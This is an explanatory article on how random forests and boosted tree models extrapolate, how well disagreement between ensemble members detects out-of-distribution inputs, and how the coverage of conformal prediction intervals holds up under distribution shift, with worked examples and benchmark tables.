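A random forest also cannot predict outside the range of its training targets, because its prediction is an average of those targets with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu, 2019) illustrates this with forecasts of corn yields in Iowa's counties. Yields have risen as seeds and farming methods improved, but a forest cannot forecast a yield above the highest in its training data. In some years the weather was also hotter and drier than in any training year. The forest's root mean squared error for 2015 was slightly more than 10% higher than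 that of a linear regression.

They also simulated 1,500 training rows in which the target included the term 10Z, with Z between 0 and 0.8. In 300 test rows, Z ran up to 1. The errors became large once Z exceeded 0.8, as one would expect, because the forest misses the remaining rise, which reaches 10 × 0.2 = 2 at Z = 1.

The limited range of the training targets matters even when every feature stays within its training range. In one test on concrete, the 735 training samples all had a compressive strength above 25 megapascals, and the 295 test samples were weaker. Every prediction was therefore too high, whatever the mix of ingredients.

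The limit also applies to the disagreement between trees. If all predictions lie between 0 and 20, their standard deviation is at most 10, and it reaches 10 when half of the trees predict 0 and the other half predict 20. In the worked example, the forest's epistemic standard deviation at x = 1,000 is therefore at most 10, while its error is at least 1,980.

A random forest's predictions stay within the range of its training targets, which is useful for some tasks. *ForeCal* (Nigam, 2024) uses a random forest to correct a neural network's class probabilities. The training targets lie between 0 and 1, so the corrected probabilities do too. Boosted trees can predict values outside the range of their training targets.

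A boosted model can predict values outside the range of the training targets. For example, a training set has three rows and two features that are each 0 or 1. The target is 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1). Boosting with stumps, which are trees with a single threshold, starts from the average target of 0.67. With a learning rate of 1, the first stump splits on one feature and raises the prediction at (1, 1) to 1. The second splits on the other feature and raises it to 1.5. Two more stumps raise it to 1.75 and then 1.88. The limit is 2 because a sum of stumps adds the effects of the two features, and each effect is 1. A forest predicts at most 1 at this point.

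If the effects of the two features add up, the right answer is 2, which the boosted model predicts without any training data at that point. If either feature alone is enough to produce the full effect, the right answer is 1. In both cases the boosted model is constant beyond the training range of each feature, so it also predicts 2 at (5, 7).

*Generalised Boosted Forests* (2021) describes a limit on each step of its boosting method, which fits random forests to residuals. Each forest's output stays within the range of the residuals it learned from. Residuals can be any size for normally distributed targets, but for other distributions they may have a lower or upper limit. If the target is a count and the model predicts the logarithm of its expected value μ, the scaled residual is y/μ − 1, which is never below −1. One forest can then lower the logarithm by at most 1, which divides the expected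 count by at most about 2.7. The method's intervals covered too few true values near the edges of the data. The paper attributes much of this to averaging with rows closer to the centre and some to the limit on the residuals.

### Slanted thresholds

Some trees test a weighted sum of several features at each node, so their splits are slanted lines instead of vertical or horizontal ones. A slanted line continues outside the training domain, and the prediction can change where an input crosses it. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both run from 0 to 10 in training and a node tests whether x₁ − x₂ is above 5. If x₂ stays at 8 while x₁ increases, the input crosses this line at x₁ = 13, outside the training range.

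The output still becomes constant eventually. Along any straight path away from the data, a split's weighted sum rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant, so it crosses its threshold at most once. Because a tree has a finite number of nodes, there is a last crossing, after which the input stays in the same leaf. Adding rotated coordinates as extra features, as Malinin and colleagues did for the spirals, gives an ordinary tree slanted thresholds of this kind.

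*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) studies a single tree with slanted splits whose weights follow a probability distribution. To make a prediction, the method draws the weights many times and sends the input through the tree each time. The variance of the results measures the uncertainty about the route through the tree. Because each leaf holds a constant, the predictions flatten outside the training data and the variance stays within a fixed limit.

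In one experiment, the target is 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ plus a little noise. All three features lie between 0 and 1 in training and between 1.3 and 2 in the hardest test set. The training targets reach about 6 at most, while the test targets average 9.9, so the predictions of a tree with constant leaves must be too low by at least 3.9 on average. Leaves that contain a linear model or a Gaussian process do not have this limit.

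### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

Members of an ensemble disagree about some unfamiliar inputs and agree about others, depending on how the input differs from the training data.

| Unfamiliar input | Example | Do members have a reason to disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| A value beyond the training range | A house of 10,000 square feet | No more than at the edge of the data |
| A value in a gap | A medium-sized house, when the table has only small and large ones | Only if their thresholds differ and the two sides of the gap have different targets |
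| A new combination of familiar values | A large house with a garden, when only small houses in the table have gardens | Yes, unless the trees are too simple to represent combinations |
| A familiar input whose relation to the target has changed | The same house after a rise in interest rates | No |

Take y = 2x again, with closely spaced training rows between 0 and 4 and between 6 and 10, and a gap in between. If the leaves are small, the trees predict about 8 on the left side of the gap and about 12 on the right. An ordinary tree places its threshold at the midpoint, 5, or slightly off it if its bootstrap sample lacks the rows at the edge of the gap. At x = 4.5, nearly all trees therefore predict about 8 and barely disagree, although the true mean is 9. The trees disagree substantially only near x = 5, where some predict about 8 and others about 12, giving a standard deviation of up to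 2.

If each tree draws its threshold at random within the gap, as in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, a quarter of the trees predict 12 at x = 4.5. The average is then 9, which is correct, and the standard deviation is 1.73. Between training rows, the trees disagree more as the distance from the nearest row grows. Beyond the last row there is no gap in which to draw a threshold, so the variance is constant there, as in any other forest.

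Random thresholds do not make the trees disagree inside a gap in the training data if the function has the same value on both sides. For example, electricity demand can be high on cold days because of heating and on hot days because of cooling. If the training data contain only cold and hot days with equal demand, every tree predicts the same high demand for a mild day, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero.

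Suppose small houses without a garden sell for $200,000, large houses without a garden for $300,000, and small houses with a garden for $260,000. The training data has many sales of each type but no large house with a garden, so that combination of features is new. A tree that splits on size first groups such a house with the other large ones and predicts $300,000. A tree that splits on the garden first groups it with the small houses that have gardens and predicts $260,000. If half of the trees do each, the forest predicts $280,000, with a standard deviation of $20,000 across trees. The trees disagree because they use the features in a different order.

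With boosted stumps, however, every member adds $100,000 for the size and $60,000 for the garden and predicts $360,000, so the predictions barely differ. If large houses gain nothing from a garden, every prediction is $60,000 too high, and the epistemic estimate does not reflect this error. But in the heart-shaped test by Malinin and colleagues, the members' predictions did differ for the missing combinations.

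Wang and colleagues define unfamiliarity separately for each leaf, calling an input exterior if it lies outside the range of that leaf's training rows. An input can be exterior in some trees and interior in others, even if each of its values is well within the range of the whole table. The large house with a garden is exterior in both kinds of tree.

Ensemble members can also disagree about familiar inputs. Malinin and colleagues found that the members' thresholds differed near class boundaries, which raised the epistemic estimate there. Moderate disagreement may therefore come from a new combination of feature values or from an input close to a threshold.

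The relation between the inputs and the target can change while the inputs themselves stay in distribution. After interest rates rise, for example, a house still reaches the same leaves, so it gets the same predicted price and the same uncertainty, even if its market value has changed. Lawal and colleagues include two such cases in their benchmark. In one, a model trained on aircraft engines with one type of fault predicts the remaining life of engines that may have another. In the other, a model trained on a cheap air-quality sensor's autumn readings predicts the concentration of carbon monoxide in winter. At most 1.6% of the winter measurements lay outside the training range on any single feature, but the weather and the ageing of the sensor changed how its readings related to the concentration. Detecting such a change requires new measurements of the target, so no method that uses only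 the inputs can do it.

### Gaussian processes and neural networks

In a Gaussian process with a commonly used kernel, the correlation between two function values weakens with the distance between their inputs, so the training rows no longer influence predictions far from the data. Andonovikj and colleagues state that the mean then returns to the prior mean and the variance rises to the prior variance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues contrast this with decision forests, whose uncertainty does not rise smoothly in the same way with distance from the training data.

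Suppose we fit a Gaussian process to the worked example, with a prior mean of 10 (the average target), a prior standard deviation of 10, and the kernel exp(−d²/8) for two inputs at distance d. At x = 20 the kernel value for the nearest training row is about 0.000004, so the prediction is 10 and the 95% interval is 10 ± 19.7. This interval is almost ten times as wide as the tree ensemble's, but it still misses the true mean of 40. The variance of a Gaussian process with such a kernel also stops growing, at a level set by the prior rather than by the edge of the data.

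Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. According to earlier work summarised in *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026), the outermost regions have no outer boundary, and the network extends their linear functions indefinitely. Outside the data, it therefore continues the trend at the edge, whereas a tree keeps predicting the value at the edge.

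Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, 2020) proved that the predictions of very wide two-layer networks approach a straight line along any direction from the origin. In their experiments, the predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside the training range. A network can therefore learn a linear function correctly everywhere if the training inputs cover all directions around the origin. If some features are always positive in training, the slope outside the training range may be wrong. The networks generally failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

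The spread of an ensemble of ReLU networks can grow with distance, but only if their slopes differ. Suppose that three networks all predict 20 at x = 10 and continue with slopes of 1.8, 2 and 2.2. With a noise variance of 1, the three kinds of model give these 95% intervals:

| Model | x = 20 (true mean 40) | x = 1,000 (true mean 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble | 19.4 ± 2.0 | 19.4 ± 2.0 |
| Gaussian process | 10 ± 19.7 | 10 ± 19.7 |
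| ReLU ensemble | 40 ± 3.8 | 2,000 ± 317 |

The networks do well here because the true function is a straight line. If it were x², they would continue at a slope of about 20 and predict about 300 at x = 20, where the true value is 400. If the networks' slopes were nearly equal, the epistemic estimate would be small despite the error of 100. Lawal and colleagues note that members of such an ensemble may diverge or agree outside the training data. The predicted noise is also unreliable. A network that outputs log σ extends that output linearly, so σ can grow or shrink exponentially, whereas a tree model's σ stays fixed.

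How a neural network extrapolates depends on its activation function. A tanh unit levels off on both sides, so a network of tanh units eventually becomes constant along any outward path, as a tree does. The GELU network that Rocha and colleagues measured diverged from the target on both sides, even though a single GELU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU, flattens on one side only.

Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model can be right outside its training data only if its form matches the process that generated them. A constant matches a function that levels off, and a straight line matches a steady trend. Experiments do not favour either form in general. *Progression* (2024) compares a random forest with three methods designed for extrapolation and reports that the forest was the worst under every shift tested. But in Lawal and colleagues' benchmark of seven engineering datasets, the tree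 models had smaller errors than the neural networks under the most severe shifts. The root mean squared error was 0.19 of the target's range for both NGBoost and quantile forests, 0.21 for a Gaussian process and 0.36 for an ensemble of five neural networks.

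## Can disagreement between tree models detect unfamiliar inputs?

Tree models give constant estimates beyond the training range, so they might miss unfamiliar inputs. *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* describes tree-based methods as poorly suited to epistemic uncertainty for this reason. Malinin and colleagues, however, concluded that groups of boosted models detect such inputs successfully. Published results give both views some support, ranging from perfect detection to scores well below random guessing.

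A detection test mixes held-out rows from the training dataset with out-of-distribution inputs, or outsiders. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen outsider has a higher epistemic estimate than a randomly chosen held-out row. If two outsiders have estimates of 3 and 5 and two held-out rows have 1 and 4, the outsider's estimate is higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value below 0.5 means outsiders usually get the lower estimate. According to *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, detection has become a standard task for evaluating uncertainty, and researchers use it mostly as a proxy for the quality of epistemic estimates.

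### Missing combinations

The clearest success is the heart-shaped test by Malinin and colleagues. Each of the 81 combinations of two categorical features had a mean target drawn at random between 0 and 1, so the mean for one combination gave no information about the others. Ten Langevin models of 1,000 trees each disagreed about every combination inside the heart, where there were no training rows. The epistemic estimates separated these combinations perfectly from the rest. Total uncertainty did not separate them perfectly, because no rows constrained the models' noise predictions there.

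This test suits trees well because the unfamiliar inputs are new combinations of familiar categories. The means are random, so ensemble members that group an unseen combination with different neighbours also predict different values for it.

Unfamiliar inputs were harder to detect when the features were continuous. In the classification test with three spirals, disagreement near class boundaries made some familiar inputs look unfamiliar, and the virtual ensemble had difficulty distinguishing them from inputs that really were unfamiliar.

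Ustimenko and colleagues tested kernel gradient boosting on two continuous features between 0 and 1, with a target equal to their sum. The training rows filled four small patches, two near the left edge of the square and two near the right. The variance across 100 models was small inside the patches and grew outside them. But about three quarters of the area outside the patches lies within the training range of both features, so the experiment mainly tests gaps in the training data and missing feature combinations.

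### Songs among the houses

For real data, Malinin and colleagues took the unfamiliar inputs from another dataset. For example, a model trained on concrete mixtures had to distinguish held-out mixtures from an equal number of rows describing the sound of songs. These rows came from the Year dataset, which was designed for predicting when a song was released. For models trained on the Year dataset, the unfamiliar inputs came from a table of CT scan features.

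The table shows the AUROC for nine regression datasets. The first column uses the total uncertainty of one Langevin model, and the others use epistemic estimates. The last column comes from Ustimenko and colleagues, who used the same unfamiliar inputs.

| Dataset | Total, one model | Ten Langevin models | Virtual ensemble | Group of random forests | Kernel gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
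| Energy | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Protein | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Concrete | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Boston | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Power | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Wine | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Yacht | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Year | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Kin8nm | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

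On the tenth dataset, Naval, both kinds of ensemble scored 1.00, but a single model's total uncertainty scored 0.99. Ten stochastic models scored about the same as ten Langevin models on every dataset except Year, where they scored 0.67.

The Langevin models' epistemic estimates were usually much better than their total uncertainty at detecting unfamiliar inputs, although total uncertainty was better at finding errors. Kernel gradient boosting improved on the Langevin models most on Year and Wine, but it did slightly worse on Energy and fell further below chance on Kin8nm.

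The virtual ensemble did worse than chance on five of the nine datasets in the table. On Energy, it gave held-out buildings higher uncertainty estimates than songs about two thirds of the time. This may be because its members are successive stages of one training run, so they differ most where training is unfinished, which can be within the familiar data.

Malinin and colleagues also tested eight classification datasets. The epistemic estimates scored between 0.74 and 0.98 for ten Langevin models and between 0.67 and 0.93 for the virtual ensemble. They attribute the virtual ensemble's better results on these datasets to categorical features, which had increased the differences between its members in their preliminary experiments.

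### How the scaling decides the score

Song data has no column for floor area, so the researchers had to put its numbers into columns that mean something else. They normalised each numerical column of the unfamiliar inputs by the mean and variance of the training data. This description can be read in two ways, which lead to different tests.

The first possibility is that they standardized the song values with the training mean and standard deviation, as one does with ordinary test rows. This is equivalent to comparing the raw song values with the raw house values, so an outsider's position relative to the houses depends on the units of the training table. The areas of the six houses have a mean of 1,700 square feet and a standard deviation of 342. A song value of 43 in this column lies 4.9 standard deviations below the mean, so a tree treats it as the smallest house. If the table recorded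 area in thousands of square feet, the same 43 would lie 121 standard deviations above the mean, and a tree would treat it as the largest house. The choice of unit would change the outsider's epistemic estimate, and possibly the AUROC.

They may instead have rescaled each song column to match the mean and standard deviation of the corresponding training column. Most single values would then look ordinary, and only their combinations would be strange.

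Under the first interpretation, disagreement can detect some unfamiliar inputs even though trees treat a distant value the same as one at the end of the training range. An input whose values are all out of range gets the same estimate as a corner of the training domain. With eight features there are 256 corners, and many of them can be empty, like that of a very large house with a single bedroom. The models can disagree about an empty corner, and therefore about every out-of-range input that the trees send there. An input with one distant value and otherwise familiar ones is harder to detect because it shares its leaves with ordinary rows at the edge of the data.

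If the trees map every input outside the training domain to the same corner of that domain, those inputs all get the same uncertainty estimate, and the AUROC is the share of held-out rows with a lower estimate. For example, if the corner's estimate is higher than those of 45% of the held-out rows, the AUROC is 0.45.

This may also explain the result on Kin8nm, a simulation of a robot arm with eight joints. If the joint angles vary independently, no combination of them is rare. A tree that splits the ranges of six angles in half puts about 1/64 of the rows, or more than 100, in each leaf, including the leaves at the corners. The ensemble members therefore probably disagree no more about a corner than about the middle. The same would apply to the songs if they have been rescaled to ordinary values, because their combinations of values would be ordinary too.

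For categorical columns in the unfamiliar inputs, Malinin and colleagues chose a category uniformly at random, which makes rare categories common. If 1% of the houses in a table are windmills and there are five building types, a fifth of the unfamiliar inputs are windmills. The high scores on classification data may therefore come partly from rare categories instead of new combinations.

Results can differ widely between studies that use the same data and create the unfamiliar inputs in the same way. For the Wine data in the table above, the models predicted the quality grades of red wines as numbers. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* uses the same wines but treats the grades as ordered classes. Its unfamiliar inputs are also songs, scaled in the same way. Ten boosted models reached an AUROC of 0.96 in that study, compared with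 0.74 for the ten stochastic models in the regression test. The studies used different libraries, losses and tuning, so the cause of the difference is unclear, but an AUROC from one study evidently doesn't apply to boosted trees in general.

Malinin and colleagues also did not compare their ensembles with a simple check, such as counting how many of an input's values lie outside the training range. If the songs lie far outside that range, this check would detect them without a model.

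### When aleatoric uncertainty is the better detector

The study of ordered classes compares aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty as detectors of unfamiliar inputs on 23 datasets. Each ensemble has ten LightGBM models, which fit every tree to a random half of the rows. For comparison, the study repeats the test with groups of neural networks.

Among the entropy-based estimates for boosted trees, epistemic uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs best on 16 datasets, aleatoric uncertainty on four and total uncertainty on three. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, aleatoric uncertainty scored 0.87 and epistemic uncertainty 0.38. For the neural networks, epistemic uncertainty was the best of the three on every dataset.

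According to the study, the networks extend their decision functions beyond the data and become very confident there, so their aleatoric uncertainty is close to zero for outsiders. On the Wisconsin data, this uncertainty scored 0.00, meaning that practically every outsider had a lower value than every held-out row. A boosted model instead sends an outsider to an existing leaf, which may contain a mixture of classes. If all members give two classes a probability of 50% each, the aleatoric part is 1 bit, the largest possible value for two classes, and the epistemic part is zero. The total uncertainty is then high, but all of it is counted as noise.

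This explanation does not cover all the results for trees. On seven datasets, the aleatoric AUROC of the boosted trees was below 0.4, so unfamiliar inputs tended to land in leaves that were purer than usual. Whether a leaf at the edge is mixed depends on the training data, not on the unfamiliar input.

The epistemic estimate was the best of the three detectors, but it still performed poorly on some datasets. With neural networks, it scored below 0.5 on five datasets, including 0.17 on New Thyroid, where it scored 0.95 with boosted trees. With boosted trees, it scored below 0.5 on three datasets.

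Entropy detected unfamiliar inputs better than variance in this study. On white wine, for example, the epistemic estimate of the boosted trees scored 0.99 with entropy and 0.94 with variance. Measures that account for the distance between classes were better at finding errors.

### White wine and red wine

Red and white wines make a more natural test than concrete and songs, because both have the same eleven chemical measurements in the same units. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on white wines, with artificial targets from their benchmark, and compared the estimates of epistemic uncertainty for 1,500 held-out white wines and 1,500 red ones. They repeated this 15 times, with five random seeds for each of the three priors used to generate the true function.

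As a simple reference they used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input x lies from the mean m of the training rows while allowing for the spread and correlation of the features:

d(x) = √[ (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m) ]

where S is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. Suppose floor area and number of bedrooms have a correlation of 0.9. A house that is one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of about 1.0. If it is one standard deviation above average in area but one below in bedrooms, the distance is about 4.5. An input can therefore be far away by this measure even if each of its values is familiar.

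Red wines lay far from the white ones, and the Mahalanobis distance alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.982. Wizgall and colleagues removed this difference in distance by sorting all the wines into 20 groups by distance and keeping equal numbers of red and white wines in each group. On average, 134 of each colour remained: the white wines furthest from the centre of the training data and the red wines closest to it. The matched red wines still differed from the white ones in their combination of values, with much less total sulphur dioxide and a higher pH and acidity.

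| Score used for detection | All wines | Matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel gradient boosting | 0.969 | 0.572 |
| Group of NGBoost models | 0.862 | 0.519 |
| Langevin boosting, group of CatBoost models | 0.795 | 0.540 |
| Normal-inverse-gamma boosting | 0.671 | 0.558 |
| Group of neural networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Average distance to the ten nearest training rows | 0.981 | 0.567 |
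| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

Kernel gradient boosting was clearly the best tree method on all wines, but it did not beat either distance measure, and the distance measures don't require a model of the target. Normal-inverse-gamma boosting was the weakest because its epistemic estimate ranks inputs almost exactly as its noise estimate does, and the noise is barely related to the wine's colour.

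A plausible reason for kernel gradient boosting's lead is that its variance formula uses the positions of the training rows and ignores their targets. The formula in effect measures distance in terms of shared leaves. The members of the other ensembles disagree partly because of noise in the targets, and this noise also raises the estimates for some white wines.

On the matched wines, the four tree methods scored between 0.52 and 0.57, and the 95% intervals for the NGBoost and Langevin ensembles included 0.5. The matched white wines come from the edge of the white-wine data, so the methods must identify the less familiar of two unusual groups. The classifier still reached 0.954, so the eleven measurements contain enough information to separate the groups, but the classifier was trained on examples of both. A model trained only on white wine cannot learn that low sulphur dioxide combined with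 high acidity will matter.

Only the neural-network ensembles clearly beat both distances on the matched wines. The comparison uses one pair of datasets and a small matched sample, so the methods could rank differently elsewhere.

### Detection and the quality of the estimate

Because the targets in the wine test were artificial, Wizgall and colleagues could also use the true posterior variance as a detector. For the tasks with Gaussian-process functions, it scored 0.986 on all wines but only 0.643 on the matched ones. Among the matched wines, the true variance was typically 1.36 times as high for reds as for whites, but the two distributions overlapped. Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would therefore get a mediocre score on the matched wines.

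Some good estimates looked even worse. Once the effect of distance was removed, the variational Gaussian process's epistemic estimates had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true posterior variance, yet it scored only 0.534 on the matched wines. The ensemble of neural networks scored best, with a correlation of 0.37. The Gaussian process captured the differences in uncertainty among white wines well but missed the increase for red ones.

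Poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty can also detect unfamiliar inputs well. On all wines, Bayesian linear regression scored 0.979, the same as the exact Gaussian process, although it can represent only straight-line relationships. If the true function is curved, the linear model's predictions can be far off while its epistemic variance stays small, because that variance depends only on the inputs and a fixed noise level.

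Like rank correlation, the AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainty estimates, so the virtual ensemble could match the ten independent models in the heart-shaped test even with much lower estimates.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a more fundamental objection. A model learns what helps it predict the target, which may not include the differences between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Detecting the dogs by the distance between their internal representations and those of the training images gave an AUROC of only 0.537, because the task had not required the network to learn what separates cats from dogs.

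Their experiments use neural-network classifiers, but the argument applies to trees as well. Suppose that chimneys do not affect house prices and that no small house in the table has two of them. A boosted model that never splits on chimneys gives a small house with two chimneys the same estimate as any other small house. That estimate is probably accurate, so the model fails only if the aim is to find unusual houses. Kernel gradient boosting could detect the house, since its random trees split on useless columns too, but it would then assign epistemic uncertainty to a price that the data on other small houses determine well.

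Epistemic uncertainty also shrinks as the training data grow, as Li and colleagues point out, but an input outside the training domain can remain outside it. In the example y = 2x, adding rows between 0 and 10 made the trees agree more closely at x = 20, although that point was still just as far outside the data.

Paplhám and colleagues found that methods can rank very differently on detection and regret. On one collection of plant images, a method that ranked 13th of 15 at detecting images from other collections ranked third at using its epistemic estimates to identify the predictions with the highest regret under the logarithmic loss. The method that ranked first on regret was seventh at detection.

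The AUROC is a relevant measure for detection itself, but it can make a method look better than it would be in use. These tests contain as many outsiders as familiar rows, while outsiders may be rare in practice. Suppose one input in a thousand is an outsider, and an alarm detects 95% of outsiders and wrongly flags 5% of other inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it would flag 95 outsiders and 4,995 familiar inputs, so only about 2% of the alarms would be correct. A user who wants to know whether disagreement between trees is worth the extra training should test it on realistic outsiders, at a realistic frequency, and against a plain distance measure.

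## Do prediction intervals from tree models hold when conditions shift?

A lender who doesn't notice that a house is unlike those in the training data will still rely on the interval around its predicted price. Conformal prediction guarantees the coverage of such intervals (the share that contain the true value) for any model, including trees, if new data resemble the held-out data used to set their width. In October 2026, Lawal and colleagues published a benchmark of 12 interval methods, six of them tree-based, on seven engineering datasets under familiar conditions, small shifts and large shifts. For the five tree methods that always return a finite interval, average coverage fell from 0.81–0.96 under familiar conditions to 0.40–0.56 under the largest shifts.

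### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, which Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, describe as the standard method, has four steps:

1. Divide the available rows at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train any regression model on the training set.
3. Calculate the absolute error of its prediction for each of the n calibration rows, and sort these errors from smallest to largest.
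4. For a 95% interval, take the error at position 0.95 · (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q. The interval for a new input is the prediction plus or minus q.

With 19 calibration sales, the position is 0.95 · 20 = 19, so q is the largest error. If the new sale comes from the same market as the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 20. It is the largest with probability 1/20, so the interval contains the price with probability 95%. With 18 sales, the position would be 0.95 · 19 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19. There are only 18 errors, so the interval has to be infinite.

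This argument holds even for a poor model, which makes larger errors and gets a larger q but still has at least 95% coverage. The argument does require the rows to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 20 sales is equally likely. If the new sale follows a rise in interest rates, its error may have more than a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all inputs. Split conformal prediction uses the same margin q for every prediction, so if q is $60,000, the intervals may be too wide for flats and too narrow for villas even when overall coverage is 95%.

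### Conformalised quantile regression

Romano and colleagues proposed conformalised quantile regression (CQR) to give each input its own width. It starts with two quantile models, for example a quantile forest or two boosted models, which predict a band from L to U for each input. Each calibration row then gets the score

E = max(L − y, y − U)

which is positive if the target y lies outside the band and negative if it lies inside. With a band from $250,000 to $350,000, a sale at $370,000 scores +$20,000 and a sale at $340,000 scores −$10,000. The method sorts the scores, takes the one at the same position as in split conformal prediction, and calls it Q. The final interval runs from L − Q to U + Q.

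If Q is $15,000, a flat with a band from $250,000 to $290,000 gets an interval from $235,000 to $305,000, and a villa with a band from $400,000 to $700,000 gets one from $385,000 to $715,000. If the original bands were too wide, Q is negative and the intervals shrink. Romano and colleagues compared split conformal prediction with CQR on simulated data with uneven noise, using random forests and a target coverage of 90%. Both covered about 91% of the targets, but the average interval was 2.91 wide with split conformal prediction and 1.99 with CQR.

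### Three levels of shift

In most of the seven datasets, Lawal and colleagues chose one variable along which conditions change in practice. Examples are the age of concrete, the glazing of a building, the air temperature at a power plant and the speed of a ship. They then tested every method in three ways:

- **Random split.** Old and new rows come from the same part of the variable's range, so they are exchangeable.
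- **Soft shift.** Old and new rows both cover the whole range, but high values are more common among the new ones. A row one standard deviation above the mean joins the old data with a probability of 18%, and a row one standard deviation below it with a probability of 82%.
- **Hard shift.** All old rows lie below a threshold and all new rows above it. A model might train on concrete up to 28 days old and predict the strength of older concrete.

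Five datasets follow this pattern. In the other two (the aircraft engines with a new fault and the air-quality sensor in winter), the hard shift mainly changes how the target depends on the inputs.

The researchers tuned every method on old data only, because a user would have no targets from the new conditions. They used at most 3,000 training rows, repeated each test with five random seeds and aimed for 0.95 coverage. They divided each test set into groups, such as age bands for concrete, and recorded the worst group's coverage. In the table, width and error are shares of the target's range, and all figures are averages over the datasets.

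| Method | Coverage, random split | Coverage, soft shift | Worst group, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift | Point error, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.185 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.186 |
| LightGBM quantiles | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.190 |
| Split conformal, LightGBM | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.180 |
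| CQR, LightGBM | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.190 |
| Weighted CQR, LightGBM | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 (finite intervals only) | 0.36 | 0.190 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.209 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.214 |
| Group of neural networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.362 |
| Monte Carlo dropout network | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.229 |
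| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.303 |
| Quantile neural network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.391 |

On random splits, the conformal methods' coverage agreed with the theory and was at least 0.946 on every dataset. The uncalibrated LightGBM quantiles had coverage of only 0.81 on average and 0.68 on the small yacht dataset, which fits the tendency of boosted quantile intervals to be too narrow when data are scarce.

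Under the soft shift, the average coverage of split conformal prediction seemed tolerable, at 0.89 of the new targets, but it fell to 0.79 in the worst group. In the concrete, yacht and ship data, the groups are ranges of the shift variable, so the low coverage tends to affect the inputs furthest from the old data.

Exchangeability can fail even without a shift in conditions. The engine data contain many rows per engine, so Lawal and colleagues calibrated on engines that the model had never seen. When they chose calibration rows at random instead, the model had already trained on other rows from the same engines, so its calibration errors were too small. The coverage of split conformal prediction on new engines then fell from 0.96 to 0.90, and in the worst group from 0.90 to 0.78. A lender whose table lists several flats in each building has the same problem and should hold out whole buildings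 for calibration.

### Why calibration cannot move the band

The heating-load data show why coverage collapses under the hard shift. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Energy Efficiency* (2012) contains 768 simulated buildings with 12 shapes and varying amounts of glazing. The benchmark trained the models on buildings with up to 25% glazing and had them predict the heating load of 240 buildings with 40% glazing.

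Heating load rises with glazing, but trees have no split thresholds above the training range, so their predictions stop rising there. At 40% glazing, the quantile forest and CQR both predicted an average of 22.8 kWh per square metre across buildings, the same as at 25%, while the observed average was 25.4. The neural network ensemble continued the trend and predicted 24.5. Coverage was 0.02 for the quantile forest, NGBoost and the LightGBM quantiles, 0.03 for split conformal prediction and 0.04 for CQR. On the yacht data, where resistance rises steeply above the training speeds, every tree method that returned finite intervals had a coverage of 0.00.

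Calibration hardly helps, because it computes the correction from rows where the predictions were good. In the earlier example with y = 2x and training rows between 0 and 10, the tree ensemble predicts 19.37 for every x above 9.7. Held-out rows from the same range have errors of about the size of the noise, so q is about 2. At x = 20 the true mean is 40, and q would have to exceed 20 for the interval to reach it. No calibration row has an error that large, and adding ten times as many rows from the same range would estimate q more precisely but leave it near 2.

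Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) has the same problem, since its correction, Q, is also a single number calculated from the old data. For a building with 40% glazing, CQR adjusts both ends of the interval by Q, but that interval was learned from buildings with 25% glazing.

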